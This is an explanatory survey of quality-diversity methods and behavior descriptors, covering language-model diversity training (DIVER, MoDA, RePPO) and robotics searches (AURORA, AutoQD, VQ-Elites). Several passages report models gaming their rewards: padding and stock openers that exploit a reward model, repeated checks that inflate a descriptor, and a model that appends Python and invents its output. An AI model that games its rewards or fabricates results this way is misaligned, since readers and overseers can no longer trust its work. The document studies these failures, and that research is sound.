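A similar problem appeared in Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, which introduced a training method called DIVER. The method compared eight responses to each problem, using two separate measures of difference. One was how little a response's wording overlapped with that of the others, and the other was the share of its formulas that appeared in none of them.

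When the researchers rewarded all eight responses for being different, or only the incorrect ones, the responses became much longer and test accuracy fell sharply. A length penalty kept the responses shorter, but accuracy remained poor because the model could still earn reward by being different instead of correct.

The way DIVER compares responses helps explain why wrong answers were such a problem. Training depends on how far each reward *r*ᵢ is above or below the group's average μ, divided by the standard deviation σ:

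$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

On a hard problem, all eight answers may be wrong. Without a diversity bonus, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from them. If four of them receive a bonus of 0.01 and the other four 0.03, the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the values of *A*ᵢ are −1 and +1. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a tiny bonus into a full-strength signal to write wrong answers that are more unusual.

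DIVER solved this by giving the bonus only to correct responses. If all eight are wrong, none gets a bonus, so the misleading signal disappears. Hu and colleagues also capped the bonus and reduced its weight as training went on. The full method averaged 43.1 on six sets of mathematics problems, compared with 40.7 for a similar method without a diversity bonus, and the runaway growth in length did not occur.

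But requiring a correct answer doesn't rule out all padding. The response about 110 coins was correct, so it could still have earned a bonus for the unrelated question that followed. Discouraging the extra text requires a separate measure.

Hu and colleagues also argue mathematically that their bonus leaves the best strategy unchanged, but their experiments are better evidence for the method than this proof. The proof uses a standard result about rewards for changes from one step to the next, which can cancel out over a whole response. By the paper's own formula, however, these rewards add up to the response's final diversity score, which varies between responses. With a large enough weight, an unusual wrong answer could therefore outscore a correct one that resembled the rest.

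### A minimum standard for language models

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) uses a stricter quality gate, which works much like minimal criteria novelty search. Its method, MoDA, gives a model six numbered roles, such as "You are role 1", and trains it to write a different response in each. A response earns credit for difference only if a reward model scores it above a threshold. Leaving out the separate reward for quality, the main formula is

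$$\text{diversity credit}_i=\begin{cases}\lambda\, d_i & \text{if } s_i\ge\tau\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *d*ᵢ is the distance from response *i* to the most similar other response, λ is the weight on diversity, *s*ᵢ is the quality score and τ is the threshold.

The threshold depends on the prompt, because a good score on a difficult request might be a poor one on an easy request. Before training, the original model answers each prompt five times, and the reward model scores those answers. The threshold is then

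$$\tau=s_{\min}+\alpha\,(s_{\max}-\bar{s})$$

where the three values of *s* are the lowest, highest and average scores, and α is a setting that makes the gate stricter or looser. If the five scores are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 and α is 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 × (8 − 5) = 3.5. A response that scores 3 gets no credit for difference, however unusual it is.

MoDA also penalizes excessive length, answering in the wrong language and formatting faults such as mentioning the role number. Switching language is an easy way to make text look different. One of the models, GLM-4-9B, switched so often that the researchers made the language penalty at least a hundred times heavier.

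They trained other versions of the model with different rewards to test the gate. The table shows average accuracy on seven general tests when the model answered in its numbered roles. The last column shows how much its responses to open-ended prompts differed, where zero means their embeddings were identical.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| None (roles in the prompt only) | 56.6% | 0.145 |
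| Quality only | 61.8% | 0.131 |
| Diversity only | 10.7% | 0.993 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 1 | 68.0% | 0.204 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 10 | 5.7% | 0.976 |
| Quality plus diversity, weight 100 | 5.4% | 0.970 |
| Quality gate, weight 100 | 71.6% | 0.257 |

The three versions with the highest diversity scores averaged only 5% to 11% on the tests. Several of the tests are multiple-choice or yes-or-no, so these averages are worse than guessing and suggest that many responses contained no usable answer. Adding quality and diversity worked when the weight on diversity was 1 but failed when it was 10. With the gate, even a weight of 100 did not cause this failure, because a response could not make up for low quality by being more unusual.

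Measured diversity was much lower with the gate than in the failed versions, but the variety was more useful. A fully trained version gave 40 different shades of blue when asked 100 times to name one, while the original model gave 18.

Quality did fall in some cases. On a test of creative variety, a version of the model that reasons before answering became much more diverse, but its quality score dropped from 4.90 to 3.39. GLM-4-9B's score fell from 4.14 to about 2.7 on the same test, partly because it had learned to begin with phrases such as "As a model". The reward model tended to score longer responses higher and did not penalize these openings. Removing them raised the score to 3.30, recovering about 40% of the loss. These openings were also padding, but they exploited the measure of quality, so a gate that relies on a reward model can itself be exploited.

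#### How to add up the differences

MoDA measures the distance to the *nearest* other response because rewarding the average distance between all pairs can favor a few clusters over an even spread. For example, if four responses lie on a line from 0 to 1, the average distance between pairs is 0.67 when two are at each end, but only 0.56 when they are evenly spaced. The distance to the nearest neighbor favors the even spread, with 0.33 compared to 0 for the clusters.

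Chen and colleagues saw this kind of clustering when they trained a model to recommend a city to visit. With a reward for quality alone, it recommended Tokyo 97 times out of 100. When they added the average distance between responses to the reward, it recommended New Orleans 48 times and Asheville 37 times, and named only four cities. With their determinant, which falls when any two responses are nearly identical, the model named 11 cities, but three of them still accounted for 86 of the 100 recommendations.

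A formula can even give credit for difference to solutions that have become worse without becoming different. The original objective behind RePPO was

$$S=\sum_{n} f_n-\sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\;e^{-\lVert b_i-b_j\rVert^{2}/\ell^{2}}$$

where *f* is fitness, *b* is the descriptor and ℓ sets how close two behaviors must be to count as similar. The first sum rewards fitness. The second penalizes pairs that behave alike, and the penalty is larger when both are good. Four identical controllers with fitness *f* contribute 4*f* from the first sum and lose 6*f* from the second, because they form six pairs. The total is −2*f*, so they can improve it by performing worse.

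When Hedayatian and colleagues trained simulated humanoids with the exact formula, controllers often resembled one another early in training, and the formula then rewarded them for lowering their fitness. Some learned to fall immediately and never recovered. The best fitness averaged 282 over three runs, compared with 8,336 for RePPO's modified version, which always rewards a controller for performing the task better.

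### Variety in presentation only

Even a solution that does the task well and passes every quality check may differ from the others only superficially. Hedayatian and colleagues also used RePPO to train groups of five language models to solve mathematics problems in different ways. They started from two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Granite-4.1-3B, and wrote four descriptors by hand. For each descriptor, the table lists what the program measured and one way a trained model achieved a high value.

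| Descriptor | What the program measured | What one of the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Share of characters inside code blocks | Added Python after a finished solution |
| Verification | Phrases such as "let me double-check" per 1,000 words | Repeated the same check several times |
| Symbols | Share of text in mathematical typesetting | Typeset its reasoning |
| Markdown | Share of lines that were list items, headings or table rows | Used numbered lists in 99% of its solutions |

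All four values were set relative to the original model's style, and wrong answers counted as zero. Like DIVER's rule, this kept a model from looking different by writing incorrect solutions in an unusual style.

The training worked by several measures. A score that estimates how many distinct behaviors a group contains was 1.85 for the Qwen group and 2.57 for the Granite group, compared with about 1.0 for models trained independently. A simple program could identify which of the five models had written a solution more than 80% of the time, compared with 20% by guessing. Accuracy on a single attempt fell by only about one percentage point.

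Hedayatian and colleagues concluded that the models' answers differed mostly in presentation, not in strategy. One problem asked how many ways six girls and two boys could sit in a row if the boys sat together. Every model treated the boys as one unit, arranged the seven units and multiplied by two for the order of the boys. Some set this out as a list and others in paragraphs.

In one exception, a Qwen model found the area of a triangle with sides of 5, 5 and 6 by working out the height first, while most of the others shown in the paper used Heron's formula, which needs only the lengths of the sides. The group as a whole didn't solve problems that independently trained models missed, though it might have if such differences had been common. With 40 attempts per problem, the Qwen group solved 71.5% of the problems and the independent models solved 71.3%. The figures for Granite were 79.1%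 and 79.3%.

The limitation seems to come from these descriptors rather than from RePPO. In the submarine game Seaquest, Hedayatian and colleagues used the submarine's horizontal position and depth as descriptors. Independently trained players all stayed near the sea floor, while RePPO's players spread out. In four of five runs, RePPO's best player stayed just below the surface and outscored every independently trained player. Depth is also a simple measurement chosen by hand, but players had to play differently to change it, whereas a model in the mathematics experiment could change all four measurements without changing its argument.

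#### Is this gaming?

Whether superficial variety counts as gaming depends on what the designer wanted. Hedayatian and colleagues say their four descriptors characterize how a correct solution is written. A numbered list is a different way of writing a solution, so the model that used lists produced the kind of variety the descriptor measures. That might suit a designer who wants explanations for different readers, but one looking for new methods of proof would have chosen the wrong descriptor.

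The repeated checks are harder to defend, because checking a calculation again in the same way raises the count of verification phrases but gives little new reason to trust the answer. If the designer wanted more careful solutions, the model earned credit without producing them.

One Qwen model included Python in 92% of its solutions, almost always after it had already solved the problem in words. The code raised the descriptor value much as the irrelevant text did in Chen and colleagues' experiment. The model couldn't run the programs, so it made up their output, which matched what the code would have printed only about half the time. A reader could easily mistake this output for independent confirmation of the answer.

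Hedayatian and colleagues note that both behaviors maximize the descriptors as defined. The robot that walked on its elbows also met the literal definition of its cell, but it had found a new way to move. Literal compliance is therefore a poor test of gaming. A better test is whether the designer, after seeing how a solution got its descriptor value, would still want to keep it for being different.

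The designer has to replace a descriptor that measures the wrong kind of difference, such as the amount of Markdown when the goal is new proofs. If the descriptor measures the right kind of difference badly, the designer can tighten it, for example by running the code or counting a repeated check only once. Simple programs can handle some of these fixes, but separating solutions by strategy requires a way to recognize when a numbered list and a plain paragraph contain the same argument.

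## Descriptors learned from data or supplied by human and AI judges

A trained model might recognize that a numbered list and a paragraph contain the same argument, or at least pick out differences that nobody thought to write down. Researchers have trained models to produce descriptors from recordings of behavior, and have asked people and language models to judge solutions directly, usually so that the designer doesn't have to invent a descriptor for every task. Someone still has to decide what to record, how far to compress it and what to ask the judge, so these methods mostly replace one set of design choices with another. Those choices can also hide an exploit, and it may be harder to notice because learned axes usually have no names.

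An early method learned only how much weight each measurement should get. In 2016, Meyerson, Lehman and Miikkulainen, in *Learning Behavior Characterizations for Novelty Search*, recorded how often a maze robot took each action in each sensory state. They collected these records from successful runs in a set of training mazes and, in one version, gave each measurement *k* the weight

$$w_k=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\lvert s_k-\bar{s}_k\rvert^{\beta}$$

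where *S* is the set of successful behaviors, *s̄*ₖ is the average of measurement *k* among them, and β controls how strongly the formula favors measurements that vary a lot. The learned descriptors outperformed both handwritten and general-purpose ones in new mazes. But if every successful robot had responded to a wall in the same way, that response would get a weight of zero, and the new descriptor would ignore a later robot that responded differently. The designer no longer chose the weights but still chose the training mazes and the definition of success.

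### AURORA

AURORA builds the whole descriptor from raw recordings. It relies on an autoencoder, a neural network with two halves. The encoder compresses a recording into a few numbers, called a code, and the decoder tries to reconstruct the recording from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstruction more accurate. AURORA then uses the code as the descriptor, as Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, explain:

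1. Run a batch of candidates and record sensor data from each, such as a photograph taken at the end of the run.
2. Pass each recording through the encoder to get its code.
3. Add a candidate to the archive if its code is far enough from the others or its fitness is high enough.
4. At intervals, train the autoencoder further on the recordings of all the stored solutions.
5. Recompute every stored solution's code with the new encoder, and sort the archive again.

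The search repeats the first three steps at every iteration but retrains only at iterations 10, 30, 60, 100, 150 and so on. The gaps grow because the archive changes less as the search goes on.

A fixed grid would not suit AURORA, since retraining can stretch or shrink the whole behavior space. The archive instead requires a minimum distance between solutions, which the program adjusts at every iteration:

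$$d_{\min}\leftarrow d_{\min}\bigl(1+K(|C|-N)\bigr)$$

Here |*C*| is the number of stored solutions, *N* is the number the designer wants, and *K* is a small constant. If the archive is too full, the distance grows, and the next sorting drops solutions that are now too close to others. The designer therefore still sets how fine the distinctions are, by choosing the size of the archive.

#### Results on three tasks

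Grillotti and Cully tested AURORA on a maze robot, a six-legged robot and an arm that pushed a puck. For the maze and six-legged robots, the recording was a 64-by-64-pixel color picture taken from above, or 12,288 numbers. For the arm, it was 50 successive positions of the puck. They compared AURORA with a version of the same algorithm that used a handwritten descriptor, the final position of the robot or puck. They ran each method 20 times.

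All the archives were sorted into a 40-by-40 grid of final positions for comparison. AURORA covered nearly as much of this grid as the handwritten version, even though final position had not been specified as important. On all three tasks, however, the final position could be worked out from the recording. With the puck, AURORA's fitness in this grid was lower, but the paths to each final position were more varied.

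In some runs with the six-legged robot, AURORA found unintended ways to roll the robot onto its back. A picture shows the robot's tilt as well as its position, whereas a descriptor based on final position would treat an overturned robot and an upright one at the same spot as identical. AURORA also found a wider range of tilts overall than the handwritten version, as long as the code had more than two numbers.

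However, Grillotti and Cully measured this variety by sorting the robots into a separate, hand-designed grid of tilt angles. In the archive, an overturned robot was a point in a space that sometimes had ten or more unnamed dimensions. Someone browsing the archive would not have found an equivalent of the zero-contact cell that led Cully's team to the elbow-walking gait.

What is recorded also limits which behaviors any encoder can tell apart. A picture taken after three seconds doesn't show how the robot got there, so a genuine walk and the trembling gait described earlier could produce almost identical pictures. More training can't fix this, because the recording leaves out the information needed to distinguish them.

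### Why a rare exploit may vanish or stand out

Even if the recording contains evidence of an exploit, the encoder may discard it. Training reduces the average reconstruction error over the archive, so the few numbers in the code tend to encode whatever varies most among the stored solutions. This effect is easy to calculate for principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler compression method that keeps the directions of largest variance in the data and drops the rest.

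Suppose 1,000 runs each produce two readings, the robot's position and the vibration of its feet. Position has a variance of 1. Vibration is zero in every run except one, in which the robot exploits a simulator fault and the reading is *a*. That robot's position is exactly average. If *p* is the share of runs with the exploit, the variance of the vibration reading is

$$p(1-p)\,a^{2}$$

With *p* = 0.001 and *a* = 10, the variance of vibration is about 0.1. A one-number descriptor keeps position and drops vibration, so the exploit gets the most ordinary value possible. With *a* = 100, the variance is about 10, and PCA keeps vibration instead. The exploit is then far from every other run, but the descriptor no longer distinguishes the other robots by position.

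The exploit can also become visible if it spreads. If 2% of the runs had the milder vibration reading of 10, the variance of vibration would be 1.96, enough to displace position. But an exploit that the descriptor doesn't separate from other behavior has no protected place in the archive, so it will spread only if it also scores well.

Grillotti and Cully's experiments bear indirectly on both possibilities. Their two-number codes captured less variety in the robot's tilt than longer codes did, which fits the idea that a short code drops secondary differences. They also tried choosing parents by reconstruction error, reasoning that a recording the autoencoder reconstructs badly is probably unusual. This rule should favor exploits that produce strange sensor readings. On the six-legged robot, it increased coverage at first, but coverage fell after about 5,000 iterations. They suspect that the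 archive had filled with outliers that made the encoder worse.

These experiments measured coverage, fitness and variety, not the detection of known exploits. A direct test would put a fault in the simulator, add to the archive solutions that exploit it, and measure how far the encoder places them from solutions with similar scores that don't.

### VQ-Elites

*Vector Quantized-Elites* (VQ-Elites; Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis, 2025) learns the cells as well as the descriptor. It uses an autoencoder with a codebook, a list of reference points in the space of codes. Each reference point is the center of a cell, and a solution belongs to the cell with the nearest center. Every five iterations, the program retrains the autoencoder, moves the centers and reassigns the stored solutions. Each cell keeps its fittest solution, as in MAP-Elites.

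Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis compared VQ-Elites with AURORA and with MAP-Elites using a handwritten descriptor, with ten runs of each. In an open area, a wheeled robot reached almost every part of the space with both VQ-Elites and MAP-Elites, and MAP-Elites had the higher QD-score. In an L-shaped area, VQ-Elites covered far more than MAP-Elites and had the best QD-score of all the methods. The MAP-Elites grid was designed without knowledge of the walls, so some of its cells covered places the robot could not reach. Similarly, with a robot arm, the two methods had the same coverage when the arm worked normally, but VQ-Elites did better when some joints had a limited range.

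Cells that match what the robot can do make the search more efficient, but they may remove the kind of warning that exposed the elbow-walking gait. VQ-Elites places its cells where solutions have already appeared, so it is less likely to have an "impossible" cell. An odd solution joins the nearest existing cell, and later retraining may or may not move a center toward it.

Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis made choices that affect which solutions count as different, although they describe the method as free of prior knowledge about the task. For the wheeled robot, they recorded its final picture and used two-number codes and 2,000 cells. For the arm, they recorded joint angles and used five-number codes and 400 cells. They acknowledge that a poor choice of raw data or network can lead to a poor grid.

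Early archives contained many similar pictures, which biased the encoder, so the researchers removed training pictures in which the robot covered nearly the same pixels as in another. This gives unusual positions more influence on the encoder. It would not give more influence to an exploit that ended in a common position, and could even remove the exploit's picture as a duplicate.

The study also raises doubts about how dependable these methods are, because Tsakonas and Chatzilygeroudis could not reproduce AURORA's published results on a similar task, even with the published settings and after contacting its authors. AURORA improved greatly when they kept its codes between −1 and 1 and, for the first 1,000 iterations, let each new solution replace its competitor regardless of fitness. A designer who adopts a learned descriptor may therefore spend less time choosing measurements but more time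 getting the training to work.

### AutoQD

AURORA's picture could miss most of a run, but AutoQD (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) uses every step. It starts from the occupancy measure, which describes how often a controller visits each combination of state and action. Under standard assumptions, two controllers that act differently have different occupancy measures, so in principle the measure describes behavior completely.

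It is also far too large to use as a descriptor. AutoQD first converts each state and action into 100 numbers with randomly chosen cosine functions, written φ, and averages them over the run:

$$\psi=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,\phi(s_t,a_t)$$

Here *s*ₜ and *a*ₜ are the state and action at step *t*, and γ is 0.999, which gives earlier steps slightly more weight. The program averages ψ over five runs of the same controller. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that with enough runs and enough cosine functions, the distance between two controllers' averages closely approximates a standard distance between their occupancy measures. AutoQD then reduces the 100 numbers to four with a form of PCA, which it refits five times during a search.

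The proof covers the 100 numbers, not the four that remain, so an exploit can be present in the full description and absent from the descriptor. Brief exploits are especially likely to be lost. In a run of 1,000 steps, the first ten steps contribute about 1.6% of the total weight and the last ten about 0.6%. An extreme sensor reading during those steps can't make up for this, because AutoQD's cosines stay between −1 and 1. In the vibration example, by contrast, a large enough reading dominated the descriptor.

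High-scoring exploits have an advantage, though, because the PCA step gives fitter controllers more weight. Suppose one controller in an archive of 1,000 has the top score, and the others average 5% of the way from the lowest score to the highest. The top controller then gets about 2% of the total weight, about 20 times what it would get under equal weighting. The effect may be small in practice. When Hedayatian and Nikolaidis removed the weighting on one walking task, the results hardly changed over eight runs.

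#### Comparison with handwritten descriptors

Hedayatian and Nikolaidis tested AutoQD on six simulated robots, with three runs each. The handwritten descriptors recorded foot contact or, for a swimming robot without feet, the shape and path of the body. To compare methods, they sorted every final archive by these descriptors and computed its QD-score. The table gives the scores in units of 10,000. The last column is calculated from the number of dimensions in each handwritten descriptor, with ten cells along each dimension.

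| Robot | AutoQD | Handwritten descriptor | AURORA | Cells in the handwritten search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant (four legs) | 361.4 | 182.6 | 5.6 | 10,000 |
| HalfCheetah | 30.8 | 24.9 | 11.4 | 100 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 10 |
| Swimmer | 21.3 | 11.1 | 8.1 | 1,000 |
| Walker2d | 18.4 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 100 |
| BipedalWalker | 6.1 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 100 |

AutoQD had the highest score on every robot, even though the score used the handwritten descriptor's dimensions. Part of the advantage probably came from archive size, since Hedayatian and Nikolaidis note that larger collections tend to cover more of the handwritten space. AutoQD's four dimensions gave it 10,000 cells on every task, while the handwritten search on Hopper could keep only ten solutions. The comparison is fairer on Ant, where both searches had 10,000 cells and AutoQD still scored about twice as much. AURORA also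 had 10,000 cells. In this study its autoencoder trained on states from the runs, but its descriptor encoded only the last state.

The learned descriptors did less well by other measures on two of the robots. On HalfCheetah, AutoQD filled much of its archive with controllers that slid forward close to the ground with small, rapid leg movements. These controllers differed from one another but were slow, and average fitness was 903, compared with 2,526 for the search with handwritten descriptors. On Walker2d, the archive mostly contained variations in how the robot moved its lowest joints and lacked gaits that lifted the whole leg.

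Hedayatian and Nikolaidis suggest that the search found these stable movements early and then had only four dimensions to describe variety. If so, the descriptor learned to separate kinds of sliding because the archive was full of sliding, and then rewarded the search for finding more kinds. They didn't test this explanation. Any descriptor that learns from an archive it also helps to fill plausibly runs this risk, because a common unintended strategy can shape what counts as variety. The researchers identified the sliding by watching the robots, because the four numbers were hard to interpret.

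### When the model limits the search

A behavioral foundation model is a controller trained in advance on recorded behavior, and it acts differently depending on a short list of numbers it receives. Bendib and colleagues froze such a model and had MAP-Elites search over lists of 50 numbers instead of the roughly 20,000 connection weights of an ordinary controller. The designer still supplied the descriptor and the fitness function by hand.

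They compared this with several methods that searched the weights directly, on 18 tasks with five runs each. The gain was modest for simple walking. On a maze for a four-legged robot and on tasks with a robot arm and a cube, the other methods scored close to zero, while the searches with a pretrained model still found many good solutions.

The search can reach only behaviors within the frozen trained model's range, as Bendib and colleagues acknowledge. It would miss any exploit that requires behavior outside that range, however well the descriptor could have exposed it. A tester could mistake the absence of such exploits for evidence that the simulator is sound. The choice of training data therefore matters. In these experiments, random exploration produced better models than expert demonstrations because it covered a wider range of behavior.

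### Cells that move

Retraining a descriptor changes what the archive's cells mean. In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) measured how much this can matter in a system that evolves software. Each solution is a complete version of a program's source code, which language-model agents edit. Loreley computes an embedding for every file, averages them and uses PCA to reduce the average to three coordinates. It divides each coordinate into four intervals, which gives 64 cells.

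In one search for a faster version of the compression program Zstandard, Loreley recalculated the coordinates after every eight new versions. The archive admitted 51 solutions. Under the final coordinates, 22 of them (43%) would have belonged to a different cell from the one they first entered. This figure reflects all the updates in the run combined.

A person can't form expectations about a cell whose meaning keeps changing, so an unusual solution is less likely to look out of place. Drift can also remove solutions permanently. A strange version of the program may lose to a better ordinary one in the same cell. A later set of coordinates might have put the two in different cells, but Loreley rebuilds the archive only from the solutions it still holds. It does log discarded versions, so someone could sort them again afterward, but by then it is too late for them to produce offspring.

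Loreley's coordinates may also have little to do with how the program behaves. Most edits change a small part of the code, so averaging over all the files made the versions look almost identical, with a typical distance of about three millionths between them. Chen thinks the remaining differences mainly reflect which files an edit changed and which earlier version it came from, but did not test whether they correspond to different ways of speeding up the program. If one version compressed data faster and another recognized the benchmark and took a shortcut, similar edits to the same file could put both in the same cell. Chen proposes comparing the learned coordinates with random ones to see whether the learned ones help the search.

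### Asking people and language models

Human judges can respond to differences that a compression method would treat as minor. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, a 2024 paper by Li Ding, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and two colleagues, turns their judgments into a descriptor. A judge sees a reference solution and two others, and picks the one more similar to the reference. The program already has a list of features for each solution, and it learns to convert those features into a few numbers that agree with the judge. If the judge says that *b* is more like *a* than *c* is, training reduces

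$$\max\bigl(0,\;m+\lVert z_a-z_b\rVert-\lVert z_a-z_c\rVert\bigr)$$

where each *z* is a solution's position in the learned space and *m* is a margin. With a margin of 0.2, the result is zero if *b* is 0.5 from *a* and *c* is 0.9 away, so nothing changes. If the distances are the other way round, the result is 0.6, and training moves *b* closer to *a* and *c* farther away.

The judge doesn't have to define any axes, but the designer still chooses the features, the number of axes, and what the judge sees. A judge who compares final pictures can't respond to a fault that occurred earlier in the run. The judge will also seldom see a rare exploit. If one solution in 1,000 uses an exploit, only about three of 1,000 random sets of three will include it. The judge's answers about those few sets may have little effect on the learned space, even if the judge recognizes the exploit every time.

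*Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, a 2023 paper by Herbie Bradley and colleagues, puts the axis into words and gives the judging to a language model. For short stories, one axis might run from horror to romance. The model reads a story and answers a question about its genre, and the program uses the probabilities of the possible answers to calculate a position:

$$d=\frac{P(\text{romance})}{P(\text{romance})+P(\text{horror})}$$

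If the model gives "romance" a probability of 0.6 and "horror" 0.2, the story is at 0.75. A language model also judges quality, and the search keeps the best story in each interval.

This makes the designer's choice unusually easy to inspect, since anyone can read the question. The descriptor also omits whatever the question doesn't cover, so two stories with the same plot can fill different cells if one has a ghost and the other a wedding. A story might also reach its cell through a few stock phrases, much as padding raised diversity scores in language-model training. To detect this, a designer would have to compare the model's labels with human ones, especially in the cells at the ends of an axis, where selection favors exaggeration most strongly.

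### Language models that write the descriptor

A language model can also write the descriptor as code, which then measures every solution in the same way. Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026) tested this in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, using GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards. They gave a simulated robot arm four tasks: grasping a mug, opening a drawer, turning on a tap and sliding a mug across a table.

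The prompt described the task, explained what a behavior descriptor is for and listed the measurements that the simulator could provide. It asked for four moments in a run that might matter. A separate prompt asked for four "simple and interesting physical quantities" and recommended keeping all three coordinates of a position or orientation. In both cases the model also wrote the code that extracted the information. For grasping the mug, it chose these:

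- **Moments:** the first step, the first contact between gripper and mug, the first step at which the mug was off the table, and the last step.
- **Quantities:** the gripper's position, the gripper's orientation, the mug's position, and whether the mug was touching the gripper or the surface below it.

Combining every moment with every quantity gave 16 descriptors. The program kept a separate grid for each and tried to place every candidate in all 16, then chose parents from all the grids. The language model also wrote a success test and three possible fitness functions, and a short trial determined which one to use.

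Garrabé and colleagues compared this with a search that used one descriptor from the language model, and with a search that used one handwritten descriptor and a handwritten fitness function and success test. Each method had the same number of trials and five attempts per task. The table gives the average number of successful motions, as judged by an expert's test that the language model had not seen. In parentheses is the number of cells those motions filled when sorted by the handwritten descriptor.

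| Task | 16 descriptors from the language model | One descriptor from the language model | One handwritten descriptor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp the mug | 403 (376) | 145 (141) | 6 (6) |
| Open the drawer | 2,720 (334) | 110 (97) | 113 (113) |
| Turn on the tap | 13,492 (85) | 7,932 (85) | 85 (85) |
| Slide the mug | 85,518 (141) | 4,028 (138) | 110 (110) |

The larger archives were very repetitive by the handwritten measure. On the sliding task, about 600 successful motions shared each filled cell. These motions may have differed in useful ways, such as the angle of the gripper, but the totals exaggerate the kind of variety the expert had in mind. Results also varied widely between attempts at grasping, with a standard deviation of 218 around the average of 403.

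Garrabé and colleagues report that descriptors taken directly from the language model suited the tasks less well, but they don't show an example of a bad one. The list for the mug seems to include at least one, the mug's position at the first step. If the mug always starts in the same place, this descriptor puts every candidate in the same cell. That would remove all reward for variety in a search with a single descriptor, but with 16 it wastes only one grid.

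The handwritten descriptor for grasping recorded the gripper's position at first contact with the mug, so it gave little guidance while most candidates still missed the mug. Some of the language model's descriptors, such as the gripper's final position, apply to every candidate and can reward variety from the start. Garrabé and colleagues think such descriptors drove the search, while others preserved the differences that matter for the task. They expect that the handwritten descriptor would overtake the language model's single descriptor on the handwritten measure in longer searches.

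A descriptor written as a program is easier to read than an autoencoder's code, and a designer could spot the constant mug position in seconds. The designer still chooses which measurements are available and what form the motions take. Here, the gripper closed and then moved in a straight line, and the available measurements covered positions, orientations, joint positions and contacts, but not contact forces. A mug held firmly and one barely caught on a finger could both pass the expert's test, which required only that the mug touch the gripper and not the table. If the mug and gripper were in similar positions in both cases, none of the 16 descriptors would distinguish the two grasps.

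The experiment can't show whether a language model writes better descriptors than a person. It compared a single handwritten descriptor with 16 from the language model used together, and Garrabé and colleagues didn't test a set of 16 handwritten ones. When they compared one descriptor of each kind, searches using the language model's descriptor found more successful motions on three of the four tasks, but the fitness functions also differed.

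## How far the choice of descriptor changes what is found

Researchers have measured the descriptor's effect by changing only the descriptor while keeping the task and algorithm fixed. With a walking robot, almost any sensible descriptor led to similar speeds. In difficult mazes, searching with a poorly chosen descriptor did worse than selecting by fitness alone. The searches differed in how much fitness guided them, which partly explains the difference in results. Most of the experiments measured performance, but two searches can perform equally well while finding different strategies.

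### Twelve descriptors for one walking robot

The best evidence that the choice matters little comes from the six-legged robot. Cully and colleagues normally described its gaits by foot contact. In simulation, they tried eleven alternatives to see whether a damaged robot could still find a fast gait. Three described the body by which way it tilted or turned, which way it moved, or how far it strayed from a straight, steady path. Seven described the legs by the energy each one spent, the force it put on the ground, or the angle of its lower half.

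The remaining alternative imitated a designer who picks measurements without thinking. The program drew six measurements at random from the 63 in the other eleven descriptors. The researchers built 20 archives this way and eight for each of the other descriptors, running 3 million trials of MAP-Elites per archive. They then removed one leg at a time and had the robot look for a replacement gait, ten times for each archive and missing leg. This gave 1,200 attempts for the random descriptor and 480 for each of the others.

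The table shows the highest speed the robot found, in meters per second, for six of the twelve descriptors. The middle column gives the speed that 95% of attempts exceeded.

| Descriptor | Median after 17 trials | Exceeded by 95% of attempts after 17 trials | Median after 150 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot contact | 0.241 | 0.19 | 0.277 |
| Straying from a steady path | 0.241 | 0.14 | 0.287 |
| Force of each leg on the ground | 0.237 | 0.15 | 0.299 |
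| Sideways angle of each lower leg | 0.235 | 0.14 | 0.268 |
| Six measurements drawn at random | 0.232 | 0.14 | 0.274 |
| Each leg's share of the total force | 0.204 | 0.08 | 0.266 |

The last row had the lowest median of all twelve after 17 trials, about 17% below foot contact by the researchers' calculation. After 150 trials, every median lay between 0.255 and 0.299. Many of the differences were statistically significant, as expected with so many attempts, but they were small. Having an archive mattered far more than which descriptor had produced it. In a separate comparison, a robot that searched its 36 controller settings directly, without an archive, reached only 0.04 meters per second after 17 trials and 0.08 after 150.

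Foot contact was more reliable, however, which the medians don't show. With each leg's share of the force as the descriptor, one attempt in 20 ended at 0.08 meters per second or less, compared with 0.19 for foot contact. Foot contact would therefore be the better choice for a robot that had to recover on its own.

Cully and colleagues also built eight archives based on body orientation and tested each on the physical robot, five times with the robot intact and five times with one leg unpowered, for 80 attempts in all. They report that the results were qualitatively unchanged and conclude that the choice of dimensions is "not critical to get good results", although a designer can still benefit from knowing which dimensions separate different behaviors.

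The task was forgiving because the robot needed to find only one good gait. An archive could lack many kinds of gait and still do well. Fitness also favored fast gaits in every cell. When the robot tried gaits picked blindly from the foot-contact archives, the best of 17 typically reached 0.21 meters per second. The robot arm in the same paper had more difficulty adapting to two kinds of damage because its archives kept too few kinds of posture.

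### Longer and coarser descriptors in a maze

Novelty search has no fitness function to compensate for a bad descriptor, so it ought to be more sensitive to the choice of descriptor. Lehman and Stanley tested this in their hard maze. The usual descriptor is the robot's final position, and they lengthened it by recording the robot's position at up to 200 evenly spaced moments. Even with a descriptor of 400 numbers, novelty search solved the maze consistently and without a significant loss of speed.

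They also made the descriptor coarser by laying a grid over the maze and giving the same value to every robot that stopped in the same square. They tried 24 grids, the coarsest 2 by 2, with 40 runs each. Only 4 of the 960 runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 trials. The 4-by-4 grid did worst, averaging 117,107 trials, about three times as many as with exact positions. Although it distinguished only 16 outcomes, it still did far better than selection by fitness.

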